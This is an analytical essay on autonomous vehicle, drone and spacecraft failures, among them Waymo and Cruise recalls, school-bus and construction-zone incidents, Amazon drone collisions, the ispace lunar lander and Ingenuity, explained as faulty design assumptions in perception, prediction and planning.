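The filing gives no cause and does not describe the path the software predicted, so the assumption has to be inferred. The software may have assumed that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, or that it would fall into line behind the tow truck. Both assumptions are correct for nearly all traffic. Either could have led the software to predict that the pickup would soon leave the lane, but the pickup kept its angle. If so, the software gave too little weight to the pickup's tracking history, as Uber's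 software seems to have done in Tempe.

The second collision shows that the first was not a random error. When such a combination of vehicles is on the road, every car with the same software that approaches it is at risk, so the collisions are not independent. Waymo described the chance of meeting such a combination as exceptionally low, which may be true when averaged over all its driving.

Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023, and January 12, 2024, but did not describe in the filing what the new software does differently. The update may have removed the assumption or added an exception for badly towed vehicles. Testers could find out which by trying similar cases, such as a trailer that has swung out of line or a car sliding sideways on ice.

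General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, described its own prediction failure in more detail. On March 23, 2023, one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Such a bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the company reported no cause in the field for it but explained the mechanism under the defect:

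1. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop in front of it.
2. As the bus entered the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front one.
3. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
4. The bus slowed down within a few seconds, and the car began braking too late.

The impact speed was about 10 mph. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section, which it could no longer see, instead of the actual movement of the visible rear section.

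Software without a model of articulated buses might have avoided this collision, because it would have treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle and braked when that section slowed. The responsible code had been in use for only ten weeks, since its release on January 12. Modelling the bus more accurately had made the car depend on a new assumption, that a hidden section keeps moving as predicted. The car does need to keep track of hidden objects, such as a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. The mistake was giving the prediction for the hidden section more weight than the current measurements of the visible one.

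Cruise updated its vehicles two days after the collision. It concluded from tests that the same problem would not recur, but did not publish the new prediction rule. The company said the update improved performance near articulated vehicles, which suggests the change was specific to them, though it may be broader. A car pulling a trailer would be a useful similar case to test, because the trailer can hide the car in the same way.

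Cruise argued that the problem was rare because its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. However, any of those miles driven before January 12 are not relevant, because the software did not yet have the fault. The company's simulations are better evidence, since they varied the conditions of this collision and seldom reproduced it.

### Map and planning: the utility pole

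The Waymo car that hit the utility pole in Phoenix had detected it. Two of the four conditions in the filing, recall 24E-049, show where the design went wrong. The map had no hard road edge, and the pole had a low damage score.

A damage score lets a planner distinguish objects it must avoid from those it can safely touch, such as a plastic bag. On an ordinary street, a kerb separates the poles from the traffic. If the map includes that kerb as a hard edge, it keeps the car's path away from the poles, so an incorrect damage score has no effect. In the alley, the pavement was level and vehicles could drive on all of it except where a pole stood. The map was correct about the surface but gave no protection against the poles. Avoiding them therefore depended on the damage score, which treated a rigid pole as though hitting it would do little harm.

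Normal driving could easily have missed the fault. A car driving down the middle of the alley would not meet a pole, and this one moved to the side only because it was pulling over. Another object near the pole could have hidden the fault by making the car steer clear of both. If each of the four conditions held independently in one of every ten encounters with a pole (an invented figure), all four would occur together in about one encounter in 10,000. A tester who knew about the damage score could reproduce them in a single trial by placing a pole on level ground and ordering the car to pull over beside it.

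Waymo changed both the software and the map in response. The hard edge added to the map protects the car only at that location and leaves the assumption in place elsewhere. A software change that gave high damage scores to all rigid objects would remove the assumption everywhere, but the filing describes the defect as affecting poles and "pole-like" permanent objects, a narrower group. Testing the car with a low concrete block in a level car park would help show whether the software fix extends beyond that group.

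### Thin and suspended barriers

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after reports of 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions. Some involved "stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains", according to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with gates or chains that NHTSA had cited, the first in December 2022, and nine more with barriers of these types. None caused an injury.

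Waymo attributed these collisions either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded to the detection, and reported nothing in the cause field. That description could cover a failure anywhere between the sensors and the planner, so the collisions can't be assigned to one stage.

Thin objects are difficult for lidar because its beams spread out with distance. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically (an illustrative figure, not Waymo's). At 30 metres, the gap between them is

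30 × tan(0.2°) ≈ 0.10 m.

A level chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two lidar beams without touching either. The gap between the beams narrows to the thickness of the chain only when the car is about 6 metres away. A car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time. A sagging chain would cross some beams earlier, but it would return only a few points, which a filter might remove as noise. Cameras could still detect the chain.

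The vehicle could just as plausibly detect an obstacle and fail to respond to it. A gate is an obstacle only when closed, but a map may show the road continuing through it either way. The planner could then keep to its route even though the sensors had detected the closed gate. Better detection would not correct this, just as a better planner would not help if the sensors had missed a chain.

Waymo released the remedy on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26. Waymo said it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figure in the filing and did not claim to have eliminated them. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on December 11, during the rollout, and Waymo did not specify whether that car had the new software. Because the filing describes neither the cause nor the change, readers cannot tell whether the update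 removed an assumption or added an exception.

NHTSA closed the investigation on July 25, 2025, citing Waymo's two recalls and NHTSA's own analysis of the data (Shepardson, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then it had found 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Husch Blackwell's legal summary, *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), described the barrier problem as one of "detection and avoidance", which is no more specific than Waymo's own account.

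The following month, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a fallen utility line hanging in its lane. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-11546* (2025), a crash report to NHTSA, the car was traveling at 29 mph in the rain at 8:14 p.m. No one was in the driver's seat and no injuries were reported, but the car had to be towed. Waymo recorded the crash as inside the system's operational design domain.

The report gives no cause and does not state whether the software detected the line or started to brake. By August 2025 the whole fleet had received the update for gates and chains. Waymo claimed an improvement only for chains, gates and "gate-like" barriers, so the collision doesn't prove that the update failed. But a hanging line is similar to these barriers, and the update may have covered particular kinds of barrier while leaving in place a broader assumption that obstacles are bulky or stand on the ground.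 One unexplained collision is weak evidence for this, and a human driver could also miss a dark cable on a rainy night. The car's sensor recording could show whether the lidar or cameras registered the line, and a track test with cables of different thicknesses and heights could show how general the update was.

In the table below, an asterisk marks an assumption inferred from the circumstances because the company did not state it.

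| Case | Stage | Assumption | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and crossing truck, 2016 | Filtering and classification | A vehicle that requires braking is ahead, moving the same way and visible from the rear | More warnings to the driver; the assumption stayed |
| Ford BlueCruise and stopped vehicles, 2024 | Filtering | At 62 mph or more, a reported stationary object is probably a false detection* | Later versions would not have prevented the crashes |
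| Waymo and towed pickup, 2023 | Prediction | A vehicle goes where it points, or a towed vehicle falls into line* | Software update; Waymo did not describe the change |
| Cruise and articulated bus, 2023 | Prediction | The hidden front section keeps moving and the rear section follows it | Software update; possibly an exception for articulated vehicles |
| Waymo and utility pole, 2024 | Map and planning | A hard edge separates poles from the drivable surface*; hitting this pole would do little damage | Software and map update; the map change is an exception, the reach of the software change is unclear |
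| Waymo and gates or chains, 2022–2024 | Detection or response | Not stated | Software update that made collisions less likely; Waymo did not describe the change |
| Waymo and hanging utility line, 2025 | Not stated | Obstacles are bulky or stand on the ground* | None reported |

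## Hazards that are not objects: flooded lanes, closed ramps, smoke and school buses

A car can drive down a closed freeway ramp without touching anything and still endanger people working on the road ahead. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed four recalls over hazards of this kind: stopped school buses, flooded lanes, freeway construction zones and smoke. Earlier recalls concerned solid objects such as poles and gates or, in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), another car whose behaviour the software predicted with too much confidence.

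Software organized around objects plans a path through the space between them. On most roads that space is safe to use, but sometimes a car shouldn't enter it even though nothing is in the way. The lane may be flooded, or a ramp may be closed to traffic without being physically blocked. A stopped school bus with its lights flashing means children may be about to cross, and thick smoke may mean firefighters are working behind it.

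A car can mishandle these hazards in two ways. In a recognition failure, no part of the software registers the relevant fact, such as that a ramp is closed. In a priority failure, the software registers the fact but gives more weight to another rule or hazard. The two failures look the same to an onlooker but need different repairs. Better detection can't correct a priority failure, because the software already has the information.

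### The school bus and the rule against blocking it

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of such a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side, passing near the children getting off and then the stop arm.

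Waymo's first explanation, quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, was that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. That may explain why the car set off, but by the end of the manoeuvre it was driving past the stop arm.

In the recall that followed, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) described a software feature meant to keep the company's cars from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The software then prioritized clearing the path over staying stopped, and the car moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

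The feature was not new, but this behaviour began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding a priority vehicle during these encounters.

A change in prediction can expose a bad ranking of rules. Suppose the planner compares two penalties, each equal to the weight of a rule multiplied by the probability that the car is breaking it. The filing doesn't describe how Waymo's planner makes this choice, so both the method and the numbers are invented. Blocking a priority vehicle has a weight of 12, passing a school bus while its signals are active has a weight of 10, and the software gives a 95% probability that the signals are active.

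- Before the update, the estimated probability of blocking the bus is 10%. Waiting costs 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 and driving on costs 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so the car waits.
- After the update, the estimate is 90%. Waiting costs 12 × 0.90 = 10.8 and driving on still costs 9.5, so the car drives on.

The weights were wrong from the start, but they did no harm while the estimated probability of blocking the bus stayed low. Even if the car recognized the signals perfectly, the penalty for driving on would rise only to 10, and the car would still go.

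To remedy this, Waymo changed the ranking so that the software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for an active school bus. The company also made other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses. As with Cruise's model of articulated buses, a change to prediction had set off the failure. Tests of the new predictions alone might have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from how an older rule used them.

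This case only partly fits the pattern of wrong expectations about obstacles. The software had a category for the bus and a response to it, and the car had stopped or was stopping. The failure came from the design assumption that a car in the way of a school bus should clear the path, which is sensible unless the car must also stop for that bus.

Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour and noted that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. This safeguard is weaker than it may appear, because the bus hides a child walking in front of it from a car coming alongside, much as parked vehicles hide the pedestrian in the example from Nolte and colleagues. The stopping rule protects children before a driver or sensor can see them.

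### School bus incidents after the fix

Waymo installed the new software between November 5 and November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

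Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the fix, so the incidents continued, but the fix may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and an estimated 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If the number of incidents per week had fallen by two thirds, there would still have been 12 after the fix for every 9 before it. The fleet also grew in that time. Judging the change would require the actual counts, which NHTSA marked as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

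Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a count of citations can miss violations that nobody recorded or ticketed. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. However, the reply is consistent with the last publicized case in Austin, Texas, which occurred on March 25 and which the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

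CBS News reported that by December 5, 2025, the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents and Atlanta's public schools knew of six. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it described in its filing. Some of the other cases may not have led to a citation, and some may have come from a different fault.

In a later case, however, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students on the other side of an undivided road on January 12, 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

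A remote worker made the recognition error after the software had stopped the car and sent the worker the right question. The system's designers assumed that the worker would answer correctly, much as Uber had assumed that its operator would watch the road. The case therefore fits the pattern only in part, and a better ranking of the software's rules would not have prevented the incident unless the car could also overrule the worker's answer.

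The documents on the school bus problem give three different numbers of vehicles:

- About 2,000 was NHTSA's estimate in October 2025, when it opened its first investigation into the fifth-generation system.
- The recall filing of December 2025 gives 3,067, which covers every vehicle capable of driverless operation that had run the affected software. This is the figure for the size of the recall.
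- The recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895.

RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) applies the last figure to the vehicles that received the fix, which conflicts with the filing. The figure probably doesn't cover the whole fifth-generation fleet, because Waymo counted 3,871 vehicles of that generation in its freeway recall a few months earlier. The 172 missing vehicles may have left service since the first recall, but none of the coverage of the query explains the difference.

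### Water that the car detected and entered

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Transport Topics reported that this happened in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) defines the defect as the risk that a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on a higher-speed road. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system.

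Slowing down is a good response to many solid obstacles because it gives a pedestrian time to walk clear, as it could have in Tempe, and reduces the force of a collision. It helps less with flood water, which stays in the lane and is just as deep for a car that enters it slowly.

The filing does not explain why the type of road made a difference. One plausible reason is that a needless stop is more dangerous in fast traffic. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *F* the cost of driving into deep water and *S* the cost of stopping for a harmless puddle. Stopping is the better choice when

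*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *F*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for driving into water that is too deep is *F* = 20 and the penalty for stopping needlessly on a slow street is *S* = 1. The car should then stop if the probability that the water is too deep is above about 5%. If a faster road raises *S* to 10, the threshold rises to 33%, so a 20% chance would stop the car on the slow street but not on the fast road. A planner could drive on without any error in detection, and whether that is a mistake depends on the penalties its designers chose. The designers might also have left out a better option, such as stopping gradually with the hazard lights on or turning off before the water.

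So the flood recall, like the school bus recall, fits the wider pattern only in part. The software accounted for flooded lanes that might be impassable, but its response on faster roads was not strong enough.

Waymo's interim remedy did not change that response. On April 20, the day of the incident, the company narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. The restriction works only if the weather data and the map correctly indicate where water will collect, so it would not help if a water main burst on a dry day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were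 entering flooded streets. The April restrictions had apparently not been enough, although the article doesn't state whether those streets were faster roads.

### Smoke in front of a fire scene

Zoox's recall is closer to a pure recognition failure. On June 20, 2026, one of its empty robotaxis encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene nobody had closed off with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and first responders put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

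According to the company, the defect is that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. A rule like Autoware's, which correctly treats smoke as not an obstacle, prevents false alarms but doesn't account for what the smoke may be hiding or the fire it comes from.

Zoox's cars already had some ability to detect and respond to smoke, according to the filing, which describes the update as an enhancement. The filing doesn't explain what finally made the car brake. If the car detected a fire engine or a person once it was close enough, the event partly resembles an ordinary blocked view, like a van hiding a child, although smoke, unlike a parked van, is also a warning.

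Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then updated all 105 affected vehicles on July 15. It found no other event of this kind in its records, but a fleet that small would seldom encounter a burning building. The week before the recall became public, the top US auto safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). The warning covered the whole industry and was not limited to smoke.

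### Closed ramps and lanes behind cones

Cones would have helped at the fire scene only if the car had responded to them properly. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past signs and cones into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on July 2, describes two groups of incidents.

In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Of the four recalls, this one contains the clearest example of a wrong expectation about the road. The authorities had planned the closures, so the information existed before the cars arrived. If the stored map still showed the ramps as open, which the filing does not state, only the signs could have corrected it. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response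 to them.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. In its filing, Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It doesn't specify which cause applied to each car or name the other hazards.

The two causes can produce the same path, as a row of cones shows. If the cones are half a metre wide and stand 15 metres apart (illustrative figures), about 97% of the line is open space. A planner that only avoids hitting cones will find gaps much wider than the car. This is a failure of recognition, because the software detects every cone but does not identify the lane as closed. Another planner may identify the closure but assign only a small penalty to crossing it. A slow or swerving vehicle in the open lane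 could then be enough to send the car through the gap.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights and that the car "sped up". His account adds a little evidence that the car failed to recognize the zone, because a car that had recognized it and entered to avoid something else would have had little reason to accelerate. But this is one frightened passenger's memory, and the report does not establish that his car was among the seven.

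Waymo addressed both causes. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and allowed more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

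The problem returned on November 5, when three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

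Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets too. It had already paused freeway service in May (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had acted to correct similar ones in May. The June remedy was therefore insufficient, but neither the DMV nor Waymo said in its statement whether recognition or priority failed this time.

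The June remedy may also not have covered the traffic break. Police can run a traffic break without cones or signs, because they close the road by the way they drive. Waymo's filing describes an improved response to emergency vehicles only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The improvement would not have applied if Interstate 280 had no such zone or the car did not detect one. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban is broader. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

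## The same failure in drones, landers and ground robots

Designers of robots that work away from roads also have to decide where to expect obstacles and which measurements to trust. Their assumptions can be easier to find than those in a car, because they may depend only on the mounting height of one scanner or a single threshold in the navigation software.

### What a single scanning plane misses

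Many wheeled robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes rely on a lidar that sweeps its beam in one horizontal plane near the floor. It measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, but only at that height. Relying on this sensor means assuming that anything the robot could hit crosses the plane, as walls, shelving and standing people do, and that the floor continues wherever the plane is clear.

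An object that occupies the heights from *b* (its underside) to *t* (its top) crosses a plane at height *h* only if

*b* ≤ *h* ≤ *t*.

But the robot's body can hit anything at a height between its underside and its top, including a low object entirely below the plane or an overhanging one entirely above it.

Suppose a robot is 1.2 metres tall, with 3 centimetres of ground clearance and a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor. These figures and those in the table are illustrative.

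| Object | Heights it occupies | Crosses the plane? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 to 250 cm | Yes | The robot stops or steers around it |
| Table top | 72 to 75 cm | No, only the legs do | The robot drives between the legs and hits the top |
| Raised forklift forks | 50 to 55 cm | No | The robot reacts only to the truck behind them |
| Empty pallet | 0 to 14 cm | No | The robot's base hits it |
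| Glass door | 0 to 210 cm | Yes, but it may return no usable echo | The robot measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass |
| Downward step | Below 0 | No | The wheels go over the edge |

A robot can keep its programmed distance from the nearest surface it detects and still hit the forks. If the forks are 1.2 metres long and the robot is programmed to stop half a metre from that surface, it will reach the tips with 0.7 metres still to travel. Raising the scanner to 52 centimetres would let the robot detect the raised forks, but it would miss more low objects. No single scanner height would detect both the forks and the pallet, because their height ranges don't overlap.

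Lowering the scanner causes false alarms. If the robot tips forward by an angle θ, the beam from a scanner at height *h* meets the floor at a distance *h* ÷ tan θ. With a tilt of one degree, a scanner at 20 centimetres detects the floor about 11.5 metres ahead, which may not matter indoors. At 5 centimetres, it detects the floor only 2.9 metres ahead, and the robot may brake for it.

A scanner can also miss glass, even though glass does cross the scan plane. Clean glass lets most of the laser light through and reflects most of the rest like a mirror, so the scanner gets a strong echo only when the beam hits the pane almost squarely. If a glass door is 2 metres away and a wall is 4 metres behind it, the scanner may measure 6 metres of open space.

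A horizontal beam passes over the edge of a descending staircase, so its reading doesn't change. To detect the edge, a robot needs a sensor aimed at the floor. A sensor mounted 30 centimetres up and aimed at a point 60 centimetres ahead measures about 67 centimetres on a level floor, and about 105 centimetres once the beam passes the edge of a 17-centimetre step. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 m/s² needs 50 centimetres to stop, which leaves 10 centimetres to spare.

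Repeating the scan does not help, because every sweep passes under the same table top. A map the robot builds with the same scanner will also show the space between the table legs as free. The robot needs a measurement at another height or angle, from a camera or from one of the three-dimensional occupancy methods that record which parts of the surrounding space are filled.

### Two drones and one crane

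On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the boom of the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Both were MK30s, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Nobody was hurt, but both drones suffered substantial damage. An independent website reproduces the NTSB's factual reports on the first drone, in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), and on the second, in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). They give this sequence:

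- 5:30 a.m.: the crane arrives at the building site.
- About 6:58: Amazon's ground crews carry out their morning rooftop scan of the area and find nothing that would interrupt flights.
- 7:30 to 8:00: workers erect the crane.
- 9:47: the first drone departs. It hits the boom at about 9:49.
- 9:56: the second drone departs. It hits the boom at about 9:58.

The drones' planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197.3 feet and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. Either way, the route left almost no room above the boom.

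Amazon's system had detailed information about permanent structures. Before a flight, its software models the area and plans a path around "known obstacles like buildings, bridges, and power lines", according to Amazon's account of its safety tests. For temporary structures, the factual reports mention only one source of information, the ground crews' scans in the morning and at about midday. The crane went up after the morning scan, according to trade coverage in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

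The schedule relied on an area that was clear of obstructions at 7 a.m. staying clear until noon. With scans five hours apart, a structure that goes up at a random time stands for an average of two and a half hours before the next scan. Hourly scans would cut that to 30 minutes. Scanning for signs of future obstructions might have worked even better, because the crane had already been on the site for almost an hour and a half when the crews looked.

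The drone's own sensors should have been a further safeguard, but it is unclear whether Amazon meant them to detect a crane in cruising flight. Amazon says the MK30 avoids unmapped obstacles such as clotheslines "during the delivery descent". Its British site describes cameras that look for other aircraft during the flight itself. Amazon had claimed more for an earlier model, including that it could detect a static object such as a chimney in transit. Amazon also lists "erecting a crane" in the flight path among the MK30's tests. Its engineers had therefore considered cranes, much as Uber had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but two drones in a row still failed to avoid one.

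The factual reports give no probable cause and do not establish whether either drone's sensors registered the boom. The first drone's recorded track ends about 150 feet short of the crane, which is 1.4 seconds of flight at the model's top speed of 73 mph. The data would not show an attempt to swerve after that point.

CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* reports that Amazon said its internal review had found no issue with "the drones or the technology that supports them". Amazon still added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Its statement may be true in the same sense as NHTSA's finding that Tesla's Autopilot had performed as designed at Williston. If the design relied on ground crews to spot temporary structures, no component failed. The new inspections shorten the time a crane can go unnoticed, but the drones still depend on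 someone noticing it.

FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' group, argued that two strikes on one obstacle within minutes indicated a "systemic problem". The second strike makes a random fault in one aircraft an unlikely explanation. But it adds little evidence about how often such collisions occur, because both drones relied on the same morning scan. Similarly, the two Waymo cars that hit one towed pickup shared the same software.

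It does expose a separate weakness. The first drone's data stopped more than seven minutes before the second departed. Amazon says its operations team monitors the path of every flight, so the company could have held the second drone until it knew why the first had disappeared.

Amazon's drones have also hit cables in customers' gardens. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, one clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, then landed safely. About a year later, a drone leaving a garden near Detroit hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. Both had descended without hitting the cable. The software may have checked the way down more carefully than the way up, but no investigation has established that. Amazon flies nearly 6,000 drones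 a day, so two strikes are too few to judge how well its cable detection usually works.

### A correct altitude reading, rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on April 26, 2023, because the software stopped using a sensor that was working. The lander came down from an altitude of about 100 kilometres and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned. The software then estimated the altitude as zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

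The lander estimated its altitude using an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation so that the computer can work out how far the craft has moved, and a laser rangefinder pointed at the surface. The two values converged early in the descent, according to SpaceNews, and agreed until shortly before the error. The lander then crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the software attributed the jump to a faulty sensor and ignored the rangefinder's readings from then on. The rangefinder had reported the change correctly, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*.

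The function that rejected the reading is a plausibility check. It calculates

discrepancy = measured altitude − expected altitude

and discards the measurement if the discrepancy, in either direction, exceeds a threshold. The expected value comes from the last accepted altitude and the craft's estimated motion since then. ispace included the check to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke and began to produce false values.

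The following example uses invented numbers. A lander descends at a steady 50 metres per second, and its software rejects any discrepancy above 500 metres. Just after time zero, the lander crosses a cliff 3,000 metres high.

| Time (s) | Expected altitude (m) | Measured altitude (m) | Discrepancy (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | Accept |
| 1 | 7,950 | 10,950 | 3,000 | Reject |
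| 2 | 7,900 | 10,900 | 3,000 | Reject |
| 160 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Reject |

Once the software rejects one reading, it rejects the rest, because it doesn't use rejected readings to correct its estimate and each new one looks just as wrong. When the estimated altitude reaches zero, the lander is still 3 kilometres above the ground.

If the ground had fallen away the same 3,000 metres over 30 seconds, each reading would have differed from the expected value by only 100 metres. The software would have accepted each one, corrected the estimate and followed the slope down. The threshold therefore contains an assumption that the ground never drops more than 500 metres between readings.

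In the real landing the error was about 5 kilometres, although the cliff was only about 3 kilometres high. ispace's statement does not explain the other 2 kilometres. Small errors in the inertial estimate may have built up once the rangefinder could no longer correct them.

The rejected readings in the example fall by 50 metres every second, as they should for a craft descending at that speed. This suggests they are genuine, since a broken sensor would often produce erratic values. Software could reconsider rejected readings after a long, consistent run of them. This would not be safe on its own, because a sensor with a constant error of 3,000 metres would produce the same run. A terrain map could distinguish the two cases. If the map shows a 3-kilometre drop at that point, the expected altitude becomes 10,950 metres, and the reading passes.

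ispace traced the design problem to a change of plan. It moved the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The new destination was Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide that the team found more interesting, according to Deccan Herald. The assumption about abrupt drops may have been reasonable for the original approach, and the change of site called for someone to check it again.

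Removing such checks would be dangerous too. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed on a test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed and cut power to their propellers while one was 217 feet up and the other 183 feet. The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Claims Journal adds that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

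A check like the lander's might have saved these drones, because an aircraft hovering at 217 feet could not plausibly be at zero a moment later. Tightening the threshold for such a check rejects more false readings but also more true ones. When two sources disagree, a third that fails for different reasons can show which is wrong. The previous version of Amazon's drone had a backup sensor that the MK30 lacks.

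### Ingenuity and the featureless sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars on January 18, 2024, after its navigation system ran short of visual features to track. The helicopter worked out its own movement by following rocks and other features across images from a downward-facing camera. On this flight, its 72nd, it was above smooth sand ripples with few features to follow. The system had no obstacle to detect and did not reject a correct measurement.

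Ingenuity was meant to make a short vertical hop. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures, then began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. About one second later, its software could no longer find enough surface features to estimate its velocity, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The helicopter could land safely only at low vertical and horizontal speeds, and photographs indicate that it was moving fast sideways when it touched down. In the most likely scenario, it hit the slope of a sand ripple hard and tilted abruptly, and the load snapped all four rotor blades.

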